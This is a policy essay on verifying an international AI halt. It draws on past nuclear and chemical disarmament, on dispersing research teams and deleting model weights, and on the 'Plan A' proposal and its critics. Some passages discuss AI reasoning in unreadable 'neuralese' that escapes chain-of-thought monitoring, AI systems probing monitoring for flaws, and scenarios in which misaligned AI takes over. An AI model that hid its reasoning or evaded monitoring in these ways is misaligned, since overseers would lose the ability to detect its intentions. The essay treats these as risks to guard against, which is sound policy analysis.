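NATO began bombing Gaddafi's forces in March 2011, and rebels killed him that October. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament as an invasion tactic that had left the country defenseless. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for packing up his nuclear equipment and delivering it to the West. When US national security adviser John Bolton proposed Libya as a model for North Korea in 2018, North Korea's government reacted furiously.

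The lesson is less clear than those governments suggested. Libya had no bomb in 2003 and might not have had one by 2011 even if it had continued the program. Giving up the program also helped Gaddafi escape sanctions and trade with the West for several years. But Libya had lost whatever bargaining power the program gave it, while Western governments could still change their policies. Gaddafi seems to have noticed this before the war. In late 2009, Libya held up a shipment of spent reactor fuel for about a month, complaining that it had not received the rewards it expected.

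For an AI agreement, this is a reason to match each irreversible step with a similarly permanent concession from the other side. If both states destroy chips in equal batches, each can stop when the other does. A state that destroys its chips in return for access to trade or technology can later lose that access without getting its chips back.

### Iraq's destruction without witnesses

In April 1991, after a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear programs and its missiles with ranges over 150 km. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Saddam Hussein at first tried to hide the nuclear and biological programs completely. Coalition bombing had wrecked many plants, and inspectors supervised the destruction of much of what remained. The IAEA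 also removed tonnes of nuclear material from Iraq.

Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly destroying undeclared weapons without inspectors, because declaring them would have exposed its earlier concealment. It kept some missiles and parts hidden to help rebuild its missile force, then apparently destroyed those too by the end of 1991. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had hidden them, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and a former head of the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. UNSCOM could not verify that Iraq had since destroyed them. It became more suspicious and began more intrusive inspections.

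*Regime Strategic Intent* (Iraq Survey Group, 2004) shows how hard it was to reconstruct the evidence even after the 2003 invasion. The American-led group searched occupied Iraq and could question captured officials and read government files. Iraq had declared 157 aerial bombs filled with biological agents. The group judged that Iraq had destroyed at least 132 of them, but it could not find the fragments of the other 25 and was not sure that 157 was the right total. The head of the bacterial program said she had destroyed her seed cultures in early 1992, but nobody could check this, and another official had kept some until 2003.

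Iraq's imported missiles were easier to account for. The Soviet Union had supplied 819 Scud-B missiles, and by 1997 UNSCOM had accounted for all but two. It could check the wreckage and Iraq's launch records against a delivery figure from outside Iraq. No foreign supplier had a comparable figure for the biological agents Iraq grew itself. For the same reason, China could probably account for imported AI chips more convincingly than for chips it made itself.

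### Why Iraq could not prove it had disarmed

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes the choice Iraq's leaders faced from 1991 to 2003. Revealing more about their past programs would make the Security Council less likely to lift sanctions, but the sanctions would also stay if they kept denying the programs. Each truthful correction showed that an earlier declaration had been false and gave inspectors a reason to doubt the new one.

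Braut-Hegghammer adds that Iraq's leadership could not fully control the people who carried out its decisions. Officials disagreed about what to admit, and some people acted on their own. The Iraq Survey Group found, for example, that two scientists had kept enrichment documents and technology, apparently on their own initiative, in the hope of resuming the work one day. A leader in that position cannot guarantee that even a sincere declaration is complete.

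By early 2003, Iraq was cooperating extensively, and Kelley says the IAEA thoroughly documented the absence of a nuclear program. American intelligence agencies still wrongly believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program and probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical agents. Gaps in the accounts of weapons destroyed 12 years earlier helped make the case for invading Iraq, though Washington also had other reasons to distrust Saddam.

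South Africa had also destroyed its weapons in secret and shredded most of the papers, yet inspectors believed it. It had kept the uranium, which they could weigh, as well as the plant's operating records and some of the parts. It also offered access "anywhere, any time, any place – within reason". It had avoided repeated false declarations, though its first inventory was far from candid. Destruction without witnesses can therefore sometimes be proved, but only if the owner preserves other evidence that inspectors can test.

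A government that shreds AI chips on its own as a gesture of goodwill loses expensive hardware, and it may also make a rival more suspicious if it can't prove the chips were destroyed. Suppose sales records show that it owned a million H100-equivalents, and it declares 800,000 and says it has destroyed the rest. Without proof, a cautious rival would have to treat the missing 200,000 as a hidden stock. At the rate in the earlier example, those chips could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about 72 days. Anyone who shreds chips before a treaty exists should at least film the work, keep the scrap and preserve the serial numbers and purchase records.

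### What cooperation changed

South Africa, which had volunteered, received a positive verdict after 21 months of checks. Libya waited almost five years for the IAEA to report that its questions were no longer outstanding. Iraq never satisfied the Security Council before the invasion, although inspectors had stronger legal powers there than in the other two countries. Cooperation explains only part of these differences, because Iraq's programs were much larger and South Africa's change of government made its promises more believable.

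Imposed disarmament ended Iraq's nuclear program and its ability to make long-range missiles in quantity. But inspectors could not force a convincing explanation of Iraq's past activities, which had to come from Iraqi officials and records. States that negotiate as equals would have even less power to obtain such an explanation, which is another reason to reconcile chip records before destroying any chips.

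An AI agreement should also make searches routine. Kelley notes that the IAEA can in theory demand special inspections but has hardly ever done so, with minor exceptions in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Such a demand can cause a diplomatic crisis, so the agency prefers informal "transparency visits" that the host can present as voluntary. These visits suited South Africa, but a state with something to hide can refuse them. Kelley also warns that inspectors who give up a right find it hard to get back.

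### Which capabilities decayed

Saddam wanted to keep the knowledge behind his weapons. From about 1992, his government moved many nuclear scientists into related jobs in military industry and did not let them leave the country. It gave them large pay raises in the late 1990s. Despite these efforts, the Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq's ability to restart a nuclear weapons program "progressively decayed" after 1991. Charles Duelfer, who directed the investigation, said Saddam "was further away in 2003 than he was in 1991", according to Salon (2004). The group's chapter *Issues Related to Nuclear Weapons Design and Development* reports that investigators found none of the facilities Iraq would have needed to make a bomb's uranium parts.

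The other programs did not all decay at the same rate.

| Capability | What Iraq still had in 2003 | Estimated time to restart |
|---|---|---|
| Simple biological agents | Skilled staff and civilian equipment | A few weeks to a few months |
| Mustard agent in large quantities | Chemicals, civilian plants and skilled staff | Three to six months |
| Nerve agent in significant quantities | Skilled staff, but not enough of the imported chemicals | Within two years, if Iraq could import them |
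| Nuclear weapons | Scientists and a few documents | No published estimate |

The nerve agent figure comes from one former Iraqi expert. Many of the people the group interviewed were also prisoners who feared prosecution and had reason to play down what they had done. The order is still plausible, because a small team can grow bacteria with equipment from a vaccine or pesticide plant, while a nuclear program needs specialized plants that Iraq had lost and could not easily import. Scientists who stay in the country therefore preserve some capabilities much more than others.

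Iraq's missile program decayed least, because the Security Council let Iraq keep building missiles with ranges up to 150 km, which kept engineers employed and factories running. Oil revenue also began to return after Iraq accepted a UN program in 1996 that let it sell oil to buy food. Iraq took in more than $11 billion outside the UN's controls before the invasion, and missile work sped up after inspectors left in 1998. By 2002, the army had received the Al Samud II, which UN experts found exceeded the range limit, and engineers had drawn up plans for missiles that could fly 400 to 1,000 km. Iraq was still destroying its Al Samud IIs under inspection when the war began.

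The comparison is imperfect because missiles are easier to build than nuclear weapons and the missile program started from a stronger position. Still, it suggests that people kept on a payroll also need equipment and suppliers to maintain a capability, and that permitted work can preserve most of a forbidden one. An AI agreement that allowed training runs just below its limit would likewise keep engineers in practice and clusters in good repair.

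Expertise and equipment can also move abroad when a program closes. Kerr's *Final Iraq Report Downplays Brain Drain* reports that when the CIA released the last part of the Iraq findings in April 2005, it listed missing scientists and missing equipment among the remaining risks. A state that dismissed its AI researchers would also risk losing them to other countries, and much of what they know would be useful to any country with enough chips.

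## Dispersing research teams and deleting model weights

A government can't remove what engineers know, but it can break up the teams that use that knowledge and delete the models they have trained. Both steps cost far less than closing fabs. Dispersing a team adds delay only if much of its skill exists only in its members, and deleting weights adds delay only if no usable copy survives.

### Skill that documents do not hold

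Most people who can ride a bicycle can't explain how they do it, and nobody learns to ride from written instructions. Sociologists call this kind of skill tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, citing Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie of the University of Edinburgh, defines it as knowledge that nobody has put into words or symbols, and perhaps nobody could.

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that building nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. Textbook physics would survive disarmament, but if the experienced designers died without training successors, the weapons could be partly uninvented, because a later generation would have to go through something like the original invention again.

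MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* gives the detailed evidence, starting with how badly the Manhattan Project's physicists underestimated their task. An early plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Turning known physics into a working device had raised one engineering problem after another, such as how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles.

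The two researchers also interviewed American weapons designers. By the late 1980s, the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, yet they called a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25% of it. They said a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. One estimated that the country had about fifty good designers. Another had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design and found it impossible.

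Attempts to build nuclear weapons from documents partly support the argument. In 1945, the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb. Soviet scientists still took four years to build their copy, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. The Livermore laboratory opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's written records, but its first three tests were disappointing, partly because it chose to try new designs.

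Some evidence points the other way. Outside the United States, each country's first test seems to have worked. Much of the Soviet effort went into producing plutonium, so the four years are weak evidence of how hard the design itself was. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a Livermore experiment in which three young physicists with no weapons experience had to design a bomb from open sources. They succeeded, though only on paper, and when they proposed a test, experienced bomb designers calculated the result for them.

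MacKenzie concedes that the designers had reasons to stress their own judgment. Some were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, and the designers worked on compact, finely tuned weapons, which tolerate less error than cruder ones. A state starting again would also know that a bomb is possible, and it could hire people from nuclear power and the explosives industry. MacKenzie's remaining claim is only that lost skill would slow rebuilding. After a long enough gap, even a state with complete records would need considerable effort to rebuild, and others might notice in time.

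### Remaking Fogbank

The United States faced this difficulty when it needed more of a classified material, code-named Fogbank, that is used in several of its warheads. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank until 1989, and the government later dismantled the plant. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began a program to refurbish the W76 submarine warhead, which required more Fogbank. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that NNSA had kept few records of the manufacturing process and that almost all the experts had retired or left.

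NNSA allowed two years to relearn the process in a new plant. The plant opened about a year late, in 2006, and in March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. An emergency effort failed, and NNSA produced the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went to fixing production, $23 million to developing a substitute and $24 million to keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby.

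Investigators eventually traced the problem to an impurity. The old purification process had left some of it in the material, and a later step depended on it, which nobody had recorded. The new plant purified the material more thoroughly and made a worse product. Better record-keeping would probably not have helped, because nobody had thought to test or control the impurity.

NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency says the main difficulty was starting a complex process from scratch after closing the old plant, though it admits that retirements made this harder. The Center also rejected a newspaper's conclusion that the warhead delays confirmed a general loss of expertise. The dates partly support NNSA's account. It had relearned the process and was making good Fogbank by spring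 2008, about two years after the new plant opened, which is the time it had originally allowed. The plant had not been ready until six years after the program began.

### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to do other work

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments feared that its unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad, so they began to fund civilian research at the scientists' institutes. One American program, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, started in 1994. By October 2007 it had completed or was running 929 projects involving about 200 facilities, according to Bellona (2008), a Norwegian environmental group.

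The US Energy Department said the program had engaged more than 16,770 scientists. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2008) examined 97 projects with about 6,450 participants and found that more than half had never claimed any weapons experience. GAO also told Congress that the department had overstated the number of private-sector jobs it created. FEDweek reported that officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian weapons institutes told the auditors the program helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. American money was therefore helping some institutes renew the workforce it was supposed to redirect.

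The audit showed who received the money, but not whether it kept people from leaving. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and published the results in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria, and those with Western grants were less willing to go. These were only stated intentions, but they suggest that badly targeted payments can still do some good.

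### Dispersing AI and chip teams

A government could break up its AI teams in several ways, which differ in what they take away.

| Measure | What it takes away | How others could check | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close frontier teams | Daily practice and shared routines | Site visits, payrolls, interviews | The same people regroup under another name |
| Bar certain research | Experience with new methods | Interviews, whistleblowers | Secret or mislabeled work |
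| Pay people to change field | Staff available at short notice | Tax and employment records | The government calls them back |
| Track where people go | Nothing, but regrouping becomes visible | Job changes, travel, people who drop out of sight | Privacy objections, secret posts |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on the second measure, along with interviews and whistleblowers, to enforce its research ban. The ban also covers work that would undermine verification. The halt could last for decades, long enough for a generation of researchers to retire.

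The Soviet experience is a reason to pay people directly instead of paying their laboratories. A laboratory with a grant for harmless research keeps its team, its managers and its ability to recruit. But inspectors can watch one laboratory more easily than a thousand people in separate jobs, so dispersing researchers makes it harder to spot them regrouping unless the government tracks them.

A small share of researchers staying in the field could be enough to rebuild frontier AI. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model names about 200 contributors, including data annotators and business staff. If 3,000 people have frontier skills, which is toward the top of the estimate in If Anyone Builds It, and 95% of them change careers for good, the other 150 could probably staff a project of DeepSeek's size. Paying all 3,000 people $1 million a year would cost $3 billion every year, about the price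 of 100,000 H100s.

The government is also the party most likely to break the agreement, and it would know where its former researchers live. It could appeal to their patriotism, offer them large salaries or conscript them. Reassembling a team would then take months, and in the earlier rebuilding example, a team had seven months to spare because the chips took longer.

Dispersal matters more if a state has hidden chips that are ready to run. In the earlier example, 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about 145 days. If the state first needed five months to reassemble its team, breakout would take about 295 days, more than the 240 days that the other parties needed. A state that had hidden 100,000 chips would probably try to hide a team as well, but each additional person who knew the secret could become a whistleblower.

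AI researchers may also be quicker to replace than bomb designers. Developers have trained very large language models only since about 2020, so none of today's experts needed a ten-year apprenticeship, and newcomers can practice on small models at little cost. Chip engineers are more like the Fogbank workers, because much of their skill concerns particular machines and production steps. China's EUV prototype depended on former ASML employees, which suggests that such people can take much of their knowledge with them. Dispersing chip engineers would lengthen the delay if their fabs had closed, but engineers whose fabs kept making phone chips would stay in practice.

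Dispersal also raises serious objections about rights. These researchers have broken no law, and a ban on their work would restrict what they write as well as what they build. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Suppression can also backfire. In 1979, the US government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The suit failed, and MacKenzie notes that it drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of its guesses.

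Forbidding researchers to emigrate would conflict with the right to leave one's country under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Paid agreements that restrict where researchers can work are easier to defend. According to press reports in 2025, Google DeepMind already had some British staff on contracts that barred them from joining a competitor for up to a year after leaving.

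### When a model can do part of the team's work

MIRI noted in its 2025 draft that some large technology companies attributed a substantial fraction of their code to AI. By late 2026, AI models write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research. This weakens the case for dispersal, which depends on skill being hard to copy. A model that can do some of a researcher's work is a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it.

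Nobody knows how much of a team's judgment such a model captures. During the pause in American nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961, weapons designers came to depend more on their computer programs, and one recalled that young colleagues "really believe them if the old timers have left". A small AI team might likewise trust a powerful model too much. But unlike the designers, who could not set off a bomb, the team could check the model's ideas by training small models for a few days.

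If a kept model let each researcher do the work of three, a state that wanted the output of 150 people would need to recall only 50. The smaller group would be quicker to assemble and easier to keep quiet. An agreement that dispersed the teams but left the models in place would therefore add less delay as the models improved.

### Deleting the strongest models

The September 2026 proposal to set limits by breakout time also suggests deleting the weights of the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Its author argues that these models would greatly speed up work on their successors. Their developers sell access without releasing the weights, so governments would know which companies to approach. Deletion would also hurt competitors that train models on the answers of stronger ones, a method called distillation. The author thinks Chinese companies have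 relied heavily on distillation.

A few companies hold the weights, but they hold many copies. Running a model with a trillion weights takes at least 25 H100s, and in practice perhaps 32. A company that served such a model on a million H100s would have about 31,000 working copies, besides its backups. Inspectors could watch technicians wipe the known servers and destroy the backup drives, but they could not show that nobody had made another copy. A copy would fit on a pocket-sized drive that uses no power and lasts for years in storage.

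Inspectors in South Africa could compare the uranium that entered a plant with the uranium that left it. They could not account for model weights this way, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Interviews, access logs and rewards for whistleblowers could make cheating riskier, but an honest government could not prove that it had deleted every copy. It might not even know whether other copies existed, since a foreign intelligence service could have stolen the weights earlier, in which case deleting the owner's copies would leave the thief with the only one.

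The proposal also acknowledges that deletion can set a state back no further than the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It puts these six to eight months behind the leading closed models. Thousands of people and companies already have copies, so no government could recall them. Most of the loss would fall on American companies, because they own the strongest closed models while China's leading developers publish many of their best ones, so the United States would want something in return.

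Retraining a deleted model is expensive but affordable for a state. Repeating the Grok 4 training run would take about 350 million H100-hours, or roughly $700 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Developers usually also spend heavily on experiments before the final run, but if an agreement deleted only the weights, a state could skip most of those experiments by using the code, data and notes it had kept. It could also train a new model by distillation, using a large collection of the old model's saved answers.

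The time that deletion adds depends on how many chips remain. By the earlier figures, a million H100s could train a replacement model in two weeks, while 10,000 would need about four years. If the weights had been kept, those 10,000 chips could run about 300 copies of the model on the first day. Deletion is therefore most valuable after deep cuts in hardware, but a hidden copy would also be most valuable to a cheater then.

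Governments reluctant to lose a model forever could encrypt it and divide the key among themselves, so that none could open the file alone. This would preserve the model for safety research or for use after the halt. As with deletion, the weakness is that a government might have kept an unencrypted copy.

### Which knowledge fades

The rates in this table are rough judgments. Nobody has measured them for AI.

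| Kind of knowledge | How fast it fades | What preserves it |
|---|---|---|
| That the task is possible | Never | Public memory |
| Published methods and open-weight models | Hardly at all | Copies in many countries |
| Private code, data and weights | Only when the last copy is gone | Hidden drives, theft |
| A team's shared routines | Months after it closes | Calling back the same people |
| Researchers' judgment | Years | Permitted research, a kept model |
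| Factory skills | Years, faster once the plant is gone | Ordinary chip production |

After the American strikes on Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, Dawn reported that a spokesman for the country's atomic energy organization said nuclear knowledge "cannot be destroyed". That fairly describes the first two rows. It is less true of the last three, but those skills fade slowly. In the first year of a halt, almost every researcher could still resume the work, so dispersal would add little warning when the parties had the least experience of each other's compliance. After ten years it might add a lot, if the parties had not kept models that could do the researchers' work.

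## Keeping compute but leaving it open to destruction

The measures described so far would leave a state with less to restart from. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would instead have the United States and China keep building AI data centers, but each would put its new ones where the other could easily destroy them. The AI Futures Project is a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in disaster. Plan A is its recommendation for avoiding such a race. Co-author Thomas Larsen wants the development of superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026).

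### How Plan A would work

In the scenario, the two countries make a deal in 2029. They declare their AI chips, inspect each other's data centers and publish what their research clusters are doing. From about 2030, they hold back new algorithms and let AI advance mainly through added compute. In the mid-2030s, they pause once AI matches the best human experts and use it to study how to make stronger systems safe. They allow superintelligence in 2040.

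If this deal collapsed, both countries would start racing again with far more compute than they had before it. Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which Kokotajlo explains in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal failed, each country could seize the other's sites, and the staff would presumably destroy the chips before they could be captured. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country.

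Either method might be enough alone, but Kokotajlo would use both. A hacker might defeat the codes. Putting a data center across the border from a rival's army is a simpler guarantee. The authors worry that if the sites were farther away, the two countries might fight over them, one might capture them intact, or neither might bother to destroy them. Mongolia and Canada are only examples of possible hosts. Kokotajlo expects some countries to want the role, because a host would gain influence over AI, including the power to destroy the data centers itself.

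Each country would also keep an agreed reserve of chips in cold storage, which would survive a collapse. The reserves would be smaller than the stock in use and would preserve the balance of power from before the deal. They could also hold models built by safer methods, and chips that can run only those models. Plan A is meant to keep breakout from becoming much faster than it was before the deal. It would not make breakout slower, because the reserves, like other stored chips, could be back in use within weeks.

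Plan A resembles a 2025 proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which rivals deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. It also recommended openness about data centers and placing them far from cities. But it relied mostly on data centers' existing vulnerability, whereas Plan A would increase that vulnerability by treaty.

### Why the authors want more compute

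The paper expects safe AI to be less efficient than unsafe AI and calls the difference a safety tax. Today's leading models reason largely in a written chain of thought, which people can read for signs of bad intentions. Future models might instead reason in internal numbers that nobody can read, sometimes called neuralese, because this is more efficient. If keeping reasoning readable required ten times as much compute, a country whose compute was growing quickly could make up the difference within a year or two. With a fixed stock of chips, keeping it readable would slow the country's work tenfold.

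Kokotajlo also thinks a larger model of a familiar kind is only slightly riskier than its predecessor, while existing safety methods might not work on a new kind of model. A government also can't erase knowledge of an algorithm the way it can destroy a data center.

Compute is also easier than algorithms to keep away from a covert project (a secret AI program that violates the deal). A new data center in Mongolia doesn't make chips hidden elsewhere more productive, but a new algorithm may if it leaks.

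Verification would be cheap compared with the data centers. According to the interview's summary, the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and the continuing cost would be perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data center.

### The risks the authors expect

Members of the team have published their own estimates of what could go wrong. These are judgments, informed in some cases by models.

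| Question | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Will the deal break down or seriously decline within ten years? | About 50% |
| Will a covert project overtake the declared ones, or come close enough to force them to speed up? | About 20% |
| How much of the world's compute could a Chinese covert project divert? | About 0.5% |
| Will a total catastrophe happen even under Plan A? | About 15% |
| Will governments adopt Plan A or something like it? | 5% to 20% |

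If the risk of breakdown is the same every year, a 50% chance over ten years works out to about 6.7% a year. The deal would then have a 25% chance of lasting 20 years and a 12.5% chance of lasting 30. The authors prefer Plan A to a complete shutdown, which they call Plan S, mainly because they expect any deal to fail eventually and want to use the time it provides to make AI safer.

About ten tabletop exercises that began with a deal like Plan A also influenced their view. On average, these went better than exercises without such a deal. But in roughly two of them, players capped compute without being able to see how companies used it, and safety research made little progress. A new US administration then lifted the cap, and misaligned AI took over. Such exercises largely reflect what the players already believe.

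If the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, the 0.5% estimated for a covert project would be 250,000. That is about four times the largest hidden stock that would still allow enough warning in the earlier examples. Those chips could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about 58 days.

*Plan A* accepts this risk because the declared projects would have far more compute and would keep advancing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports that the team expects inspectors to locate 98.5% of existing chips. The team calculates that even if China hid the other 1.5%, China would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves. Kokotajlo adds that if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in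 two years, today's largest companies could probably do it in months, so having no deal would be even more dangerous.

### How fast a collapse could be

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, sees the growing stock of compute as Plan A's main weakness. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the plan to a city that keeps a fire outside its gates while filling its streets with dry wood. Davidson uses the growth rates in Plan A's own supplement, where compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100-fold in total, and about another 100-fold by 2040. The authors estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

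| Year of collapse | Compute relative to 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Length, if it would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 12 months |
| 2033 | About 100 | About 25 times faster | About two weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 | About 600 times faster | Less than a day |

In a comment on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a reader objected that research depends on more than compute. If an experiment takes a week, more chips won't shorten it. Suppose such waiting made up a tenth of the original year. The explosion would then take about 50 days in 2033 and 37 days in 2040. This seems more plausible than a single day, but it is still much less than the 180 days governments needed to agree on sanctions in the earlier example, so they would have to decide in advance what to do.

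The deal would also build up a stock of unused algorithms. Companies would publish their research, and the member countries would ban the methods they considered too dangerous. A government that broke the deal could adopt all the banned methods at once. More countries and companies would also have enough compute to try this.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, a faster one is not much worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion, Plan A could create a new danger.

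### Whether anyone would destroy the data centers

Davidson doubts that governments could detect a violation in time. Even a few days' delay might be too long, because the violator could copy its new model and algorithms to another site before losing its data centers. It could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for flaws in the monitoring. In response, Kokotajlo proposes publishing the activity logs of research clusters in real time, so that inspectors, rival companies and the public can all watch them. That should catch open violations quickly, but it is less useful if the violator has falsified the logs.

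Destroying the data centers quickly may be hard too. The violator might fly in troops to defend them, or might have secretly disabled the permission codes. Davidson suggests banning each country's forces from the region around its own data centers. A third AI power would make this harder. If Europe caught up, some of its data centers might be within reach of China and others within reach of the United States, so neither could destroy them all without the other's help.

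Davidson worries most that governments would choose not to destroy anything. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps the United States from attacking Russia, but under Plan A the same fear would protect a violator. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and join the race.

The cold storage reserves would make China even less willing to act. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%, but the reserves are split 80% to 8%, the same split as before the deal. China would go from a little over half of American compute to a tenth of it. The reserves are meant to keep either side from benefiting from a collapse, but a country that had caught up during the deal would lose that progress.

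Destroying data centers would not be enough if the fabs survived. With compute growing fivefold a year, the stock doubles about every five months, so by the restocking formula the violator could replace everything it lost in about five months. Plan A therefore also places fabs and robot factories in zones that the rival can destroy. By the late 2030s, according to Davidson, carrying out the threat of destruction would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

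Kokotajlo replies that the cost should be huge, so that governments would destroy each other's chips only to stop something they feared more, and not over a tariff. But he concedes that they might be too afraid to act in an ambiguous case. For example, a new American president might let companies begin an intelligence explosion because they seemed to have solved the safety problem. Other governments might have doubts but not be frightened enough to wreck their own economies. Kokotajlo still considers this better than the present situation, since the world would have had several more years to prepare.

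That concession matters because violations may often be ambiguous. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that radar can detect a missile launch, but nothing comparable can show that an AI project has become too dangerous, so governments would have to rely on experts who disagree. The essay also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they lead to destruction, and that a country whose economy depended less on AI chips might trigger the destruction to weaken its rival. One of the scenario's authors replied that even a loosely organized deal would be an improvement and invited proposals for a better one.

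Davidson suggests getting around hesitation by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centers if they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but it would also prevent a person from catching a false alarm. The added credibility doesn't seem worth that risk when there is no clear sign of a violation.

### Stopping hardware growth instead

Davidson's alternative is to ban new AI chips and fabs and let AI improve slowly through better software. If such a deal collapsed, the countries would need time to build more compute. Kokotajlo calls this "very reasonable" and says he would be happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centers.

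The main drawback is that better software would also help a covert project. If software efficiency tripled every year, the rate MIRI cites, a hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents could do after five years what would have taken 24 million at the start. Allowed progress would have to be much slower than that, or the methods would have to stay secret. Davidson suggests favoring algorithms that work only on very large clusters, and designing software and chips together so that the software runs badly on other hardware.

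The strongest argument for starting this way is that it makes changing course easier. If the countries later found they needed more compute for safety, they could lift the ban and build it. If they began by building and then found they could not reliably monitor or destroy the data centers, they would have to persuade the owners to give up assets that much of the economy depended on.

Davidson also worries that Plan A would help China catch up in both compute and algorithms. Keeping hardware at its current level would preserve more of the American lead, but China might then refuse to sign.

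### The exchange over full dismantlement

When the AI Futures Project announced Plan A, a reader asked why governments willing to go that far would not simply dismantle the supply chain. They could destroy many of the existing chips, the fabs, the EUV machines and the equipment for making those machines, and disperse the teams. The reader estimated that rebuilding all this and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive the deal if it failed.

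One author answered that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make covert projects more important. A hidden project with 100,000 GPUs would be tiny compared with the declared ones under Plan A, but it might be the only serious project left in a world that had given up advanced AI. By 2040, its algorithms might be 10 to 100 times more efficient, and it might be a few years from automating AI research while governments were still arguing about how to restart.

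The reader was not persuaded, and argued that countries that had blown up their own EUV machines would be too frightened of AI to start a covert project, and that spies would probably find one if it existed. The project's chips would mostly fail after about five years of use. Even if it succeeded, there would be no large data centers or robot factories to take over, whereas Plan A would provide plenty of both. Another commenter doubted that fear would prevent covert projects, because each country could still gain an advantage by cheating, however much it feared AI in general.

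The reader's point about worn-out chips is stronger than it first appears, because a cheater that left its chips switched off to make them last longer couldn't test new algorithms on a large scale. To make the progress the author described, it would have to run the chips and wear them out. At the chip lifetimes Epoch AI estimates, few chips hidden in 2030 would still work in 2040. The author's objection is much more serious for the first several years, before the chips fail.

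### Whether the halt is meant to end

The choice between these plans also depends on what the parties want to happen afterward. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys treaties on weapons and the environment and finds that none sets specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. They mainly specify how an unhappy member can leave. The paper also considers what conditions an AI agreement should set for raising a limit on training compute. A fixed date is easy to verify but a poor guide to whether AI has become safe to develop. Progress in safety research is a better guide but harder to judge. A long period without AI accidents would be weak evidence of safety, and someone who wanted to prolong the limits could cause an accident on purpose.

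Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose that notice period because the fastest construction of a frontier data center took about four months, so the parties would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

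Dismantling fabs fits badly with a five-year agreement. A new fab takes at least two years to build, so a country that wanted chips when the halt ended would have to start building by the third year. Other governments could not easily tell whether that construction was lawful preparation or breakout. Finke notes a similar problem with any fixed end date, since developers could use the last years to prepare for a restart.

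For a halt of several decades, the slow restart would be an advantage, and Plan A's growing stock of compute would be hard to justify. Kokotajlo says he might favor a shutdown if he became convinced that such deals could last that long.

Governments undecided on whether the halt should end could start by capping new AI chips. They could later lift the cap and have new chips running in about half a year, or keep it while they negotiated over dismantling the fabs. Plan A would make the second option harder each year, because more of the economy would come to depend on the new data centers.
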